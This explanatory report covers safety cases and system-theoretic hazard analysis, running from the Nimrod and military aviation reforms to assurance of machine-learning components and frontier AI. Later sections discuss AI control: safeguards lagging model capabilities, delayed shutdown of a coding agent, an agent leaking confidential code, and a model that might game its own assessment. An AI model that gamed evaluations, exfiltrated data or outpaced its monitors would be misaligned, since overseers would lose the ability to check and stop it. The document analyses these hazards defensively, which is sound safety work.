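Under the current rules, the official in charge of buying an aircraft owns its safety case during development and must hand it to the duty holder early enough to allow any further tests the duty holder needs before the aircraft enters service. The case has to show that the aircraft is safe to operate and that its users operate it safely, so the manufacturer's assessment of the equipment is only one part of the evidence, alongside training, maintenance and procedures. If two organisations fly the same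 type of aircraft in different ways, each needs its own safety case. This rule addresses the problem RobotCorp faced when it tried to reuse a case written for Google DeepMind's own deployments.

In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline each make a safety argument for their own part of the work. The Military Aviation Authority thinks this works because civil flying takes place in a stable and well-understood setting, whereas military aircraft do many different and often dangerous jobs. The uses of a general-purpose AI model vary even more, so by the same reasoning someone would need to be responsible for the combined safety argument for each use.

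### Did the reforms work?

The evidence is mostly favourable but limited. In 2012 the MAA External Audit Panel found that duty holders understood the concept of risk to life, which appeared to be embedded at their level, though more work remained. A 2014 audit judged the regulator effective and fit for purpose.

The MAA External Audit Panel (2017), made up of nine people from British, French and German organisations, reported that its interviewees thought the duty-holder model "added real value" and that the regulator had improved safety culture. However, the panel gathered evidence for only five days, mainly from interviews and documents, and many interviewees were themselves duty holders. Their views do not show whether accidents became less likely. Accident figures might not show this either, because losses like XV230's are so rare that a change in their frequency could take many years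 to appear.

The panel also found that some people in military aviation still appeared to rely on the regulator to "ultimately act as goalkeeper" and catch whatever they had missed, much as the Nimrod project team had relied on its contractor and adviser. The panel recommended that the regulator check whether its audits struck the right balance between reviewing duty holders' management systems and testing the safeguards themselves, and consider unannounced audits.

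Information still did not reliably reach the people who assessed risk. The regulator received about 13,000 safety reports a year, but the system that stored them had no electronic link to the regulator's assurance database. Staff had known about problems with two aircraft, the Sentry and the Tutor, for about six months, but the database did not show them. The panel described the regulator's risk assessment as a manual exercise based on subjective, backward-looking charts.

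The regulator found similar weaknesses in the safety cases. Its manual, which draws on research from 2016, reports that safety cases were too often collections of evidence with no coherent argument connecting it to the overall claim. Many also kept equipment risks separate from the combined risk to life, making it hard to see how one affected the other. The reforms had given someone authority over the whole argument, but in many cases that argument was still incomplete.

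The regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, has since taken a more positive view, and its policy document, *MAA01 Issue 11*, describes the management of risk to life as "sufficiently mature". But it is still working on how to keep safety cases accurate once aircraft are in service. A draft rule in its *NPA 25 48*, from 2025, would have duty holders plan how to use safety data to check routinely that a safety case's claims remain true. Such a check could have exposed the Nimrod's figure for leaking couplings.

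Hazards like the one that destroyed XV230 are also still hard to assess. Engineers look for them with zonal hazard analysis, which examines how parts that share a space could affect one another. The AAPWG, a British working group on ageing military aircraft, notes that many aircraft entered service before this technique was established, and that later modifications may have invalidated existing analyses. Duty holders must therefore find their own way to assess the risk, sometimes without the design information they need, so they may not know how large it is even though they have the authority to act on it.

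## Safety cases that link a machine-learning component to a system hazard

The Nimrod's safety case gave a wrong leak rate for fuel couplings, which any of the aircraft's mechanics could have corrected. Such errors are harder to notice in a machine-learning component because its developers report accuracy scores, and the link between a score and an accident is rarely obvious. Researchers at the University of York have developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for tracing that link.

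Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe six stages for assuring a machine-learning component in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Engineers define the component's role in the system, set its safety requirements, prepare the data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. Each stage ends with a written argument, and together the arguments form the component's safety case. One recurring example, the pedestrian detector of a self-driving car, comes from earlier work by the University of York and the engineering company Bosch, published as *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020).

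### From the hazard to the detector

The hazard is that the car fails to stop while someone is on a pedestrian crossing. Gauerhof and colleagues turn this into a requirement that the whole car must stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The requirement would be the same if the car used no machine learning. They also specify the conditions in which it must hold, called the operational design domain: British roads, in daylight and variable weather, with people crossing only at the crossing. In any other conditions, the car has to switch to a safe mode or hand control to a driver.

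The next step is to work out what the car needs from the detector, which draws a box round each pedestrian in images from a 30-frame-per-second camera.

| Applies to | Requirement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing | The hazard |
| Detector | From 50 metres away, identify pedestrians on the crossing or within a metre of it | A calculation of braking distance |
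| Detector | Miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five | The frame rate and what the next component can tolerate |
| Detector | Place each pedestrian within 50 cm of their true position | A judgement about the safety margin |
| Labels in the data | Draw a box that contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% too large in any dimension | The 50 cm limit, and the need to leave free space on the road |

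Gauerhof and colleagues judged the 50 cm margin sufficient for pedestrians. A test can show whether the detector locates people to within 50 cm, but not whether that is accurate enough to keep them safe.

The 50-metre figure also needs checking, although it looks firmer. It is meant to be the distance the car needs to stop from a top speed of 60 km/h, with comfortable braking that takes off about 20 km/h every second. A car braking at that rate stops in three seconds and covers only about 25 metres. Fifty metres is how far it would travel in three seconds without braking. The overestimate adds a safety margin, but it makes the detector's task harder than necessary, and no test of the detector would reveal it.

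The limit of one missed frame in five relies on the next component, which ignores single-frame changes. But if engineers count misses over a whole second, the detector could miss a pedestrian for six frames in a row and still meet the limit. At 60 km/h the car would travel more than three metres in that time.

None of these figures is a limit on how often the car may fail to stop. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) shows how a team might set such a limit, using stop signs instead of pedestrians. The team would start with the number of signs that a careful and competent driver misses in 1,000 miles, compare it with the number of signs on the route, and allow for the many frames in which each sign appears. The paper's example requires the detector to find a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. The paper does not give the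 driver's miss rate, so the 95% illustrates the method and should not be read as a measured safety threshold.

The team must then express the requirement as something a developer can measure. Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how accurately it places them. Because a single score can hide a weakness in one of the three, developers must also show that a model reaching 0.90 meets each of the original requirements.

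### Data, tests and the way back to the claim

Training data partly determine what the detector will recognise, so AMLAS also requires them to be relevant to the car's surroundings, cover the full range of conditions, be accurately labelled and represent each type of case adequately. Gauerhof and colleagues checked JAAD, a public collection of driving videos, against these requirements. The cameras were suitable, but the videos came from North America and Eastern Europe and included no British pelican crossings. They also showed no fog, which the car would have to drive in, and no running pedestrians, people with disabilities or people carrying umbrellas. In most images the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres.

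A neural network trained on these videos had an average miss rate of 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Distant people look small, so the detector was weakest at the distances where the 50-metre requirement matters most.

Gauerhof and colleagues could not test the one-in-five limit because, although the JAAD labels follow each pedestrian from frame to frame, the team had no access to a processing pipeline that could do the check. An average miss rate cannot replace this test because it doesn't show whether the misses are concentrated on one person. A detector that misses everyone in a fifth of frames has a miss rate of 20%, and the car could cope with that. The miss rate is also 20% if the detector finds four people in every frame but never finds a fifth, whom the car might hit.

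This difference also matters after deployment. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that compensates for a detector with 80% accuracy by taking a majority vote over a series of frames. If the detector misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames, and each miss is independent, a vote over 15 frames will be wrong only about 0.4% of the time. But misses within a single component can also have a common cause. If the detector never recognises one pedestrian in 50, perhaps because of their clothing, the vote will fail for at least 2% of pedestrians however many frames it includes.

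Under AMLAS, a separate team verifies the model on difficult data that the developers have not seen. Developers who knew the test images could fix those failures without fixing the underlying weakness. Engineers then install the model in the car, test the two together, and monitor whether their assumptions hold. If they have assumed daylight, for example, the car measures the light and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark.

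The safety case then follows the same chain in reverse. Test results support the claim that the model meets its measurable requirements. Expert review or simulation supports the claim that those requirements capture what the car needs from the detector. Tests of the complete car support the claim that the detector still performs as required once installed. If all three claims hold, engineers can claim that the detector meets its safety requirements in the stated conditions. Gauerhof and colleagues could not make that claim because the data did not meet the requirements, but they could list what was missing, which they could not have learned from a miss rate alone.

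In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) produced a complete AMLAS safety case for an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. They believe theirs was the first comprehensive use of the method by a team independent of its creators. The case required 34 documents and other pieces of evidence, even though the system operated only in a simulator under very restricted conditions. They also found that the formula for choosing between candidate models involved important safety decisions, such as how to weigh different kinds of error, so the whole team had to agree on it. The case did not cover deliberate attacks, which the car industry's standard for this kind of hazard excludes.

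### How AMLAS, SACE and the BIG argument fit together

An AMLAS case assumes that engineers have correctly worked out what the system needs from the component. A second York method, SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), provides the argument for that assumption. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*, SACE has eight stages and sits above AMLAS. Engineers use it to find the hazards of the whole machine in its surroundings, including when it leaves its intended operating conditions, and to pass safety requirements down through the design to individual components.

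Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) give the example of a satellite that uses a neural network to detect wildfires in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. To control this hazard, the alert service must identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures, locate each to within 200 metres and inform the emergency services within three hours of the fire's start. The network can contribute to all three, but the deadline also depends on when the satellite passes overhead and how quickly people on the ground relay the alert. Testing the network alone therefore cannot show that the service meets the deadline.

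The BIG argument puts both methods into one larger safety case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, meaning that the case must weigh safety against other values, connect technical claims with social ones, and rest on established safety practice. The top level is an ethical argument about who benefits from the system and who bears its risks. For a self-driving car, the people bearing risks would include pedestrians who never ride in one. The SACE argument about the system sits below the ethical argument and relies on arguments about the models inside the system. AMLAS covers models built for one purpose, and a separate argument covers general-purpose models. A company that adapts a general-purpose model to detect pedestrians might need both.

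The part of the argument about general-purpose models is the least settled. Habli and colleagues describe the existing templates for it as preliminary, and Paterson and colleagues state that AMLAS is mainly for traditional machine learning, not large language models. The BIG argument shows where evidence about a general-purpose model belongs, but someone still has to work out what that evidence implies for each use.

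### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains why it is difficult to link a machine-learning component to a system hazard. Traditional safety engineers work downstream, assessing a product in the setting where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers have to limit the force it can apply. The same robot in a factory mainly endangers maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

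Frontier AI companies mostly work upstream, on the model itself. They test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, largely without considering a particular product. McDermid and colleagues point out that in some upstream tests, attackers got past a model's safeguards in tens of percent of attempts, while a downstream engineer might allow one dangerous failure in a million operations. Newer safeguards do much better, but no one can judge whether an attack success rate is acceptable without knowing how the model will be used.

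Engineers have some experience assessing parts without knowing where they will be used. The car industry's main safety standard allows this, but McDermid and colleagues found it hard even for an electric motor. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, one to the rear axle, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, and the analysts had to consider every arrangement. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses.

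McDermid and colleagues suggest that upstream researchers could describe general ways in which models go wrong, and that downstream engineers could then ask how each might appear in their own product. One example is distributional shift, in which a model is used in conditions unlike those in its training data. An engineer moving a self-driving car from France to Germany would ask whether the road signs differ, whether similar signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, which affects how far away the car can read them. They present this as a research proposal, and nobody has yet shown that it works for general-purpose models.

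They also propose counting the occasions on which a safeguard had to act, rather than only the incidents that cause harm. Google DeepMind's safety framework provides for safety cases that keep incidents below a set level, but for a catastrophic harm any number above zero is too many. A company that counts safeguard actions can set a limit above zero and learn from each one before anyone is hurt. This works only if several safeguards stand between the model and the harm, and if the company notices when one of them fails.

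### Treating the model as untrusted

Bloomfield and Rushby would make the safety case depend much less on the model. They treat an AI component as an untrusted black box and rely on other parts of the system to check it. A guard examines the component's output and, if the output is unsafe, blocks it or switches to a backup. Simpler guards can check the more complex ones, and the simplest is conventional software that engineers fully understand. If everything else fails, the system should fail safely, as a train does by stopping.

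This approach suits some components well. Habli and colleagues describe a drone that uses AI to stabilise its flight. A monitor needs only a set of limits to block any command that would change the drone's direction too sharply. A pedestrian detector is harder to guard, because a monitor can detect a missed person only if it can also recognise people. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such a guard may need AI, and recommend making it as different as possible from the component it checks, so that the two are less likely to fail in the same cases.

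The two approaches overlap in practice. Hawkins and colleagues let engineers relax the requirements on a detector if a conventional component provides a backup, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum between trusting the model fully and not trusting it at all. For a safety case, it matters how much of the claim depends on the model's own good behaviour. If most of it does, a weak test result undermines the whole case, but if most of it rests on guards, the evidence has to show that the guards work when the model fails.

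Bloomfield and Rushby are especially doubtful about relying on training to make a large language model safe. They expect training to leave huge numbers of rare defects, and they call the alignment of opaque models an "intractable problem". Their alternative, an external guard, is also limited. A chatbot's guard has to determine whether an answer would help someone build a weapon, which conventional software cannot generally do. Anthropic's classifiers are guards of this kind, but they are machine-learning components that need assurance of their own.

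### Safety cases for frontier models

Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Much of the work on such cases builds on four types of argument that Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024. McDermid and colleagues summarise the four types and question two of them, inability and deference.

| Argument | Claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot cause unacceptable harm in any realistic setting | Testers may fail to find an ability that the model has |
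| Control | Safeguards prevent the harm | The safeguards may share a weakness |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended | It may behave differently outside the tests |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges that the model poses no catastrophic risk | The adviser may have the same faults as the model |

An inability argument is attractive for a model with no single intended use. If the model cannot help anyone make a weapon, its developer does not need to list the ways people might ask for that help. Once the model gains the ability, the argument no longer works, and developers must show that safeguards or the model's own behaviour will prevent harm, which depends much more on who uses the model and in what setting. McDermid and colleagues also consider deference to an AI adviser weak, because an adviser trained on similar data could make the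 same mistakes, and a model might learn to game its assessment.

In March 2026, three York researchers criticised how AI developers and alignment researchers use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds that most of these safety cases focus on the decision to deploy a finished model. The developer tests the model, finds no unacceptable behaviour and concludes that it is safe to release. An aircraft engine also has to pass tests, including for bird strikes, but its safety case relies on decisions engineers made throughout its design. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start their safety cases before training, when they could still change the training data to limit a model's knowledge of dangerous weapons, or reconsider a design that would make its reasoning harder to read.

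They also found a published template that presented test evidence as direct support for the claim that a model posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument linking the two. In the pedestrian example, that would be like concluding from the miss rate that the car is safe, without mentioning braking distance, frame rate or the size of the margin.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, put more emphasis on what is new about AI. They argue that conventional safety cases depend on stable designs and known ways of failing. Developers often discover what a general-purpose model can do only after training it, there may be no correct answer to judge its output against, and a supplier can update the model without telling the company that built a product on it. Such an update could immediately invalidate a safety case, much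 as the MCAS software analysis became outdated when Boeing extended the system to low speeds.

Lee and colleagues offer templates for combining different kinds of claim, argument and evidence, and reusable patterns for common problems. They apply their approach to an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. One pattern covers tasks with no correct answer, where developers can argue that the AI is no worse than whatever it replaces. The strength of this argument depends on its baseline, and Lee and colleagues note that the human or automated systems used for comparison often never had a formal safety assessment. The stop-sign example raises the same difficulty, since someone has to decide how careful the "careful and competent driver" is.

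The two papers agree that developers should keep a safety case up to date throughout a model's life, but they differ on how much of the older practice will transfer. Feakins and colleagues think its basic methods apply to frontier AI and that developers have neglected them, while Lee and colleagues consider those methods insufficient on their own. The pedestrian example suggests that both are partly right. Its reasoning needs no new theory, but it starts from a specific crossing, top speed and camera, and a general-purpose model has no equivalent. Templates can make missing links easier to see but cannot supply the missing facts, and Feakins and colleagues warn against turning safety cases into fixed rules.

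### Confirmation bias and recorded objections

People who write a safety case usually hope to show that the system is safe, so they may look for supporting evidence and neglect the rest. This happened with the Nimrod, whose safety case was written on the assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made a related objection to safety cases for frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues report that he thinks such safety cases harm developers' reasoning, and that he would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering evidence.

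Feakins and colleagues respond to the complaint that safety cases are written after the event to justify a decision. They argue that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. This answers the complaint but does not remove bias, because a developer can still spend years collecting mostly favourable evidence.

A more direct remedy is to record each serious counter-argument beside the claim it threatens, with the answer or a note that there is none yet. In the pedestrian case, one counter-argument would be that the data contain no foggy images, although the car must drive in fog. The team could answer it by collecting such images or by forbidding the car to drive itself in fog. A low average miss rate would not be an answer, because the average includes no foggy images.

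Who raises the objections also matters. McDermid and colleagues see merit in giving the regulator both a safety case written by the developer and an opposing "risk case" written by a red team, whose job is to find faults. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, and point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. That precedent may be weak evidence against this arrangement, because Haddon-Cave's proposal after the Nimrod accident was to rename and refocus the safety case itself, whereas McDermid and colleagues describe a second document by people who are trying to prove the first one wrong.

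Nobody has shown that either remedy prevents accidents. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics' point that little robust evidence supports even safety cases as a way of regulating, and that industries have adopted them largely because they seem sensible. Recorded objections do let the risk owner see what remains unanswered before accepting the risk.

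## Hazard analysis that starts from the whole system

AMLAS begins once engineers know which hazards a component could contribute to. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to find those hazards and their causes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has developed it since 2004. It treats an accident as a failure to control the system, which can happen even when every part works.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Navy pilot who was told to aim at the aircraft in front and fire a dummy missile as a test. Apparently nobody knew that the software could substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy missile and the target, so the software fired a live one. The pilot followed instructions and the software worked as its designers intended, so testing either one alone would not have revealed the danger.

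### The four steps

Analysts first name the losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders will not accept, such as deaths or a leak of sensitive information. They then list the hazards that could lead to each loss. A hazard has to be something the organisation can control. For example, the operators of a nuclear plant can control whether it releases radioactive material, but not whether the wind carries that material to a city. Analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint, such as that the plant must not release radioactive material. Further constraints cover what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway.

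The second step is to draw who controls what. A controller can be a person, a team or a computer program. It gives instructions to whatever is below it in the diagram and receives feedback. It also relies on a picture of what it controls, called a process model. This picture may be wrong, as when a driver thinks a car is in park but it is in reverse. Drawing the diagram can by itself reveal a team that has authority but no information, or one that receives warnings but cannot act on them. The Nimrod's project team, for example, had authority over the safety case but did not know the aircraft's true condition.

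Next, analysts take each instruction in the diagram, called a control action, and ask how it could be unsafe. There are four standard types.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example for an aircraft's automatic brakes |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the instruction | The brakes do not come on after landing |
| The controller gives it when it creates a hazard | The brakes come on during a normal take-off |
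| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The brakes come on too long after touchdown |
| The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long | The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Leveson and Thomas call these four types "provably complete", but that applies only to the types, and analysts still have to think of the circumstances in which each could occur. They must also list an unsafe action even if a safeguard is supposed to catch it. Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as major partly because it expected pilots to correct it. An STPA analyst would have listed the activation as unsafe despite that expectation.

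In the last step, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. A controller may make a bad decision despite having good information, or it may act on information that is wrong or late. Analysts also look for cases in which the controller gives the right instruction but it never arrives or does not have the expected effect. They then use each scenario to identify a requirement, a test or a design change.

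### Safeguards that do not match the model

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They reconstructed this generic company from AI developers' public documents. They define loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably restrict, check, reverse or stop the changes an AI makes in time to prevent serious harm.

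One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy. The resulting constraint is that the safeguards must match or exceed those capabilities at all times. If they fall short, the company must detect the gap and either strengthen the safeguards or limit the model to work that the existing safeguards can cover. If the gap has already led to a loss, the company must stop the model, audit the model's actions and repair the harm. It may restart the model only after validating the safeguards against the capabilities the model has shown.

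This constraint is a join, because checking it requires comparing evidence about the model with evidence about the safeguards. The system can be in a hazardous state even when both sets of test results are accurate. For example, a sandbox that passed every test with last year's model may be too weak to contain this year's.

Carlucci and colleagues do not assign the comparison to particular teams. A company could divide the work like this:

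| Team | What the constraint requires of it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Measure what the model can do with the tools and permissions it will have in use | They test an earlier version, or report after the release |
| Safeguard engineers | State the level of capability and autonomy for which they have tested the safeguards | They do not retest when the model changes |
| Release managers | Compare the two, and delay the release or narrow the model's use if the safeguards fall short | They approve the release before both results are in, or lift a restriction too soon |

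The evaluators and safeguard engineers also have to describe capability in the same terms. If the evaluators report a score on a coding benchmark and the engineers report how often a monitor catches forbidden actions, the release manager cannot tell whether the monitor is adequate for a model with that score.

The words "at all times" make the constraint demanding because, as Carlucci and colleagues point out, a company can upgrade its model overnight while its monitoring is still calibrated to the previous one. Evaluators and safeguard engineers therefore need to know about an upgrade before it happens, and someone must be able to delay it until their work is done.

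### Teams and managers in the same diagram

Carlucci and colleagues drew a diagram with three controllers: a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer and the AI agent. The engineer gives the agent tasks and permissions, the agent changes the company's code, and the oversight team can stop the agent. Because people and software appear in the same diagram, analysts ask the same questions about both.

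For example, the oversight team might stop the agent too late. The cause might be technical, such as a warning that takes too long to reach the team, or organisational, such as a company approval procedure that delays the decision even though the team recognises the problem at once. A monitor that detects every problem would not prevent harm in either case.

Other scenarios involve a person who knows the safe course but would be worse off for taking it, or two teams that each assume the other is watching. Staff may also stop taking a type of warning seriously after many false alarms. These scenarios appear in the same list as software faults and broken connections, and each can be traced to the unsafe actions it could cause.

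Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, to examine how AI developers' published safety frameworks and the relevant laws divide responsibility. They found no named person or team for four tasks: maintaining the policy on what a model may access, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents to regulators. The documents named an officer who could authorise temporary deployment before a full audit, but no one who could reduce a deployment. Companies may have assigned these tasks without saying so publicly. If they have not, a release manager could discover that the safeguards are inadequate but have no clear authority to act.

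The six losses in the analysis are all losses to the company, including loss of intellectual property, reputation, revenue and control over its own systems. Carlucci and colleagues left out harm to the public to keep the analysis manageable. STPA does not require this exclusion, since Leveson and Thomas allow any stakeholder to name a loss. A company that copied the list unchanged could complete the analysis without directly considering whether its model might lead to deaths.

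### What Mylius did and found

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) had earlier applied the method to a safety case that Korbak and colleagues sketched for a research agent inside an AI company. The agent could run experiments involving confidential code, and the company did not know whether to trust it. The analysis covered only the danger that the agent would leak the code after deployment.

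Mylius listed 14 entities, including users, AI monitors, a human auditor and the teams that design and test the safeguards. Mylius then identified six losses and 18 hazards, and focused on one loss, the theft of intellectual property, and one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company. Mylius traced four unsafe control actions to their possible causes, writing one scenario for each. Mylius chose them to show a range of causes, and they may not be the most dangerous.

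In one scenario, staff detect an attempted leak but delay shutting down the agent because the company wants to finish an urgent project. The security staff lack the authority to insist, and managers underestimate the damage a leak would cause. In another, a software bug disables a safeguard, and nothing in the system checks whether the safeguard worked. In a third, a human auditor wrongly approves suspicious work. The safety case would need evidence about the company's chain of command as well as its software.

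Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. However, Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it was a fairly easy test of STPA. Mylius also acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

The study is more useful for showing where component tests fit. If the system is safe only as long as the model lacks some ability, evaluators can use the analysis to identify that ability and test for it. The result becomes part of what managers believe about the model when they decide how to use it. Mylius also shows how to build a safety case from the analysis, with claims that link losses to hazards, hazards to unsafe actions, and unsafe actions to the evidence for each safeguard. When a component changes, the company can follow these links to find which claims to recheck.

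### Why a benchmark score cannot establish safety

The title of Kroll and colleagues' *Unsafe at any AUC* refers to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about the car industry. Nader objected that the industry blamed crashes on drivers and roads and ignored the design of its cars. Kroll and colleagues think AI developers make a similar mistake when they treat a model's performance as a measure of its safety.

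AUC (area under the curve), a common score for classifiers, is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen harmful request as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The score does not depend on how many requests are harmful, what happens after the classifier flags a request, or how much damage a missed one can do.

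Suppose a company sets its classifier to catch 95% of harmful requests, and at that setting it also flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, the classifier misses five and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, so staff may start to ignore them. If 10,000 requests in a million are harmful, almost half the flags are correct, but 500 harmful requests get through. The classifier's AUC can be the same in both cases. Whether either result is acceptable depends on the staff, the users and the harm a missed request could do.

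Kroll and colleagues object to treating a model's properties, such as its scores for bias, robustness or alignment, as proof that the system around it is safe. Adding a filter or a second model to check the first does not solve the problem, because each addition is another component. Better performance can even increase harm, for example when more accurate image recognition makes it easier to surveil people.

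They give another example from the 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that MCAS had already performed well in the KC-46 military tanker. But the MAX's version of the system differed in important ways, so the tanker version's record could not establish that MCAS was safe on the airliner.

The argument is strongest against treating a good score as sufficient. Some component evidence carries over between settings, especially evidence for an inability argument, which claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability altogether. Even that argument no longer holds if someone later gives the model tools that supply the missing ability.

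Kroll and colleagues also ask what use a test is if managers release a product that fails it. They point to site reliability engineering, the discipline that large technology companies use to keep their online services running. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will tolerate, and if a service exceeds that limit, engineers can delay new features. Managers can usually overrule them, but the company deliberately makes this difficult. An AI company could make a similar commitment about its safeguards, but it would be harder to keep. Downtime is soon noticed and costs the company money, whereas a weak safeguard may cause no visible trouble for years.

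Researchers who use these methods disagree about which risks matter. Kroll and colleagues reject a focus on disasters from hypothetical future AI because they think it distracts from how harm arises in real systems. Carlucci and colleagues use the same approach to study loss of control, a risk often associated with more advanced AI, but in the kind of coding agents that companies already use.

### Probability, judgement and size

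STPA does not produce probabilities. Leveson and Thomas designed it to find what could go wrong in the worst conditions, and Leveson argues that the probability of an accident in a complex system is unknowable. Their handbook describes an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that its cells would vent, releasing smoke, once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. For frontier AI, Mylius suggests that expert judgement may be the best guide available, because data are sparse and the possible harm is severe.

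Even with good reason to distrust a precise risk figure, a company still has to decide which hazards to deal with first. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking STPA results by the losses they could lead to, so a remote hazard ranks equally with a likely one if both could cause the same loss. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their findings because they had no data on how often the relevant events occur. They left the ranking to people inside AI companies. A company can therefore use STPA to identify which risks to estimate, but it needs probabilistic methods or explicit judgement to estimate them.

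The results also depend on who does the analysis. Both AI studies examined an agent working inside an AI company, but Mylius listed 18 hazards and Carlucci and colleagues listed eight, partly because they were asking different questions. The level of detail an analyst chooses also affects the results. The handbook advises analysts to keep to about seven to ten hazards and not to name individual components in them, whereas Mylius's main hazard names the AI agent.

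Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would probably produce different diagrams and hazards, but argue that STPA makes such judgements visible so that others can challenge them. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal procedure for writing scenarios, meant to help beginners who get stuck and reviewers looking for gaps. Reviewers can use it to spot missing types of scenario, but it cannot make up for what the analysts do not know about the company.

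Both AI studies found that organisational factors might cause people to stop an agent too late. This agreement is mildly reassuring but not independent confirmation, because Carlucci and colleagues knew Mylius's work and thanked Mylius for comments.

The analysis also grows quickly. Carlucci and colleagues identified 22 unsafe actions and about 250 scenarios for only three controllers and seven control actions. At the same rate, a company with 70 control actions would have about 2,500 scenarios to consider. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a simple diagram and adding detail only where needed. Mylius suggests concentrating on the most serious losses and reusing parts of the analysis for other products.

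Language models can do part of the hazard analysis. Carlucci and colleagues used one to draft their scenarios and another to group them into 35 general types. They warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage. A company might also end up relying on a model to look for hazards that the same model would create.

Some hazards do not fit the diagram well. Leveson and Thomas note that it does not usually show how close physical parts are to each other or how a fire might spread. The Nimrod's hot duct was a hazard of this kind, so analysts would also have needed zonal hazard analysis. Kroll and colleagues add that an analysis is valid only within its chosen boundary, and that people may be more likely to mistake a more detailed analysis for proof of safety.

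### Evidence that STPA finds more hazards

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, analysts using STPA found all the causes that traditional methods had found and many more, at much lower cost. They also report that in some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts had not been told about, and only those using STPA found the cause. The handbook gives few details of these comparisons, and Leveson and Thomas have an interest in the method's success.

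Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) ran a more independent test, reported in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. To compare STPA with two older methods, they randomly divided 21 students into three groups and had them analyse software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. One older method, fault tree analysis, starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. The other, failure modes and effects analysis, starts from each component and traces what would happen if it failed.

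The students identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA than with either older method. STPA also took them longer, which conflicts with the handbook's claim about cost, although experienced analysts might be faster. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use. The experiment was small, and a longer list of requirements does not necessarily prevent more accidents.

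Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This suggests a useful analysis need not take much staff time. But the judgement about the incidents was made in hindsight, and Thomas, the handbook's co-author, helped write the account.

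*Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) reports that specialists from American, European and Brazilian aviation regulators, NASA and the UN's aviation agency took part in an FAA-sponsored evaluation of STPA. Thomas was again closely involved. The related technical report, *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), states that it is not FAA policy.

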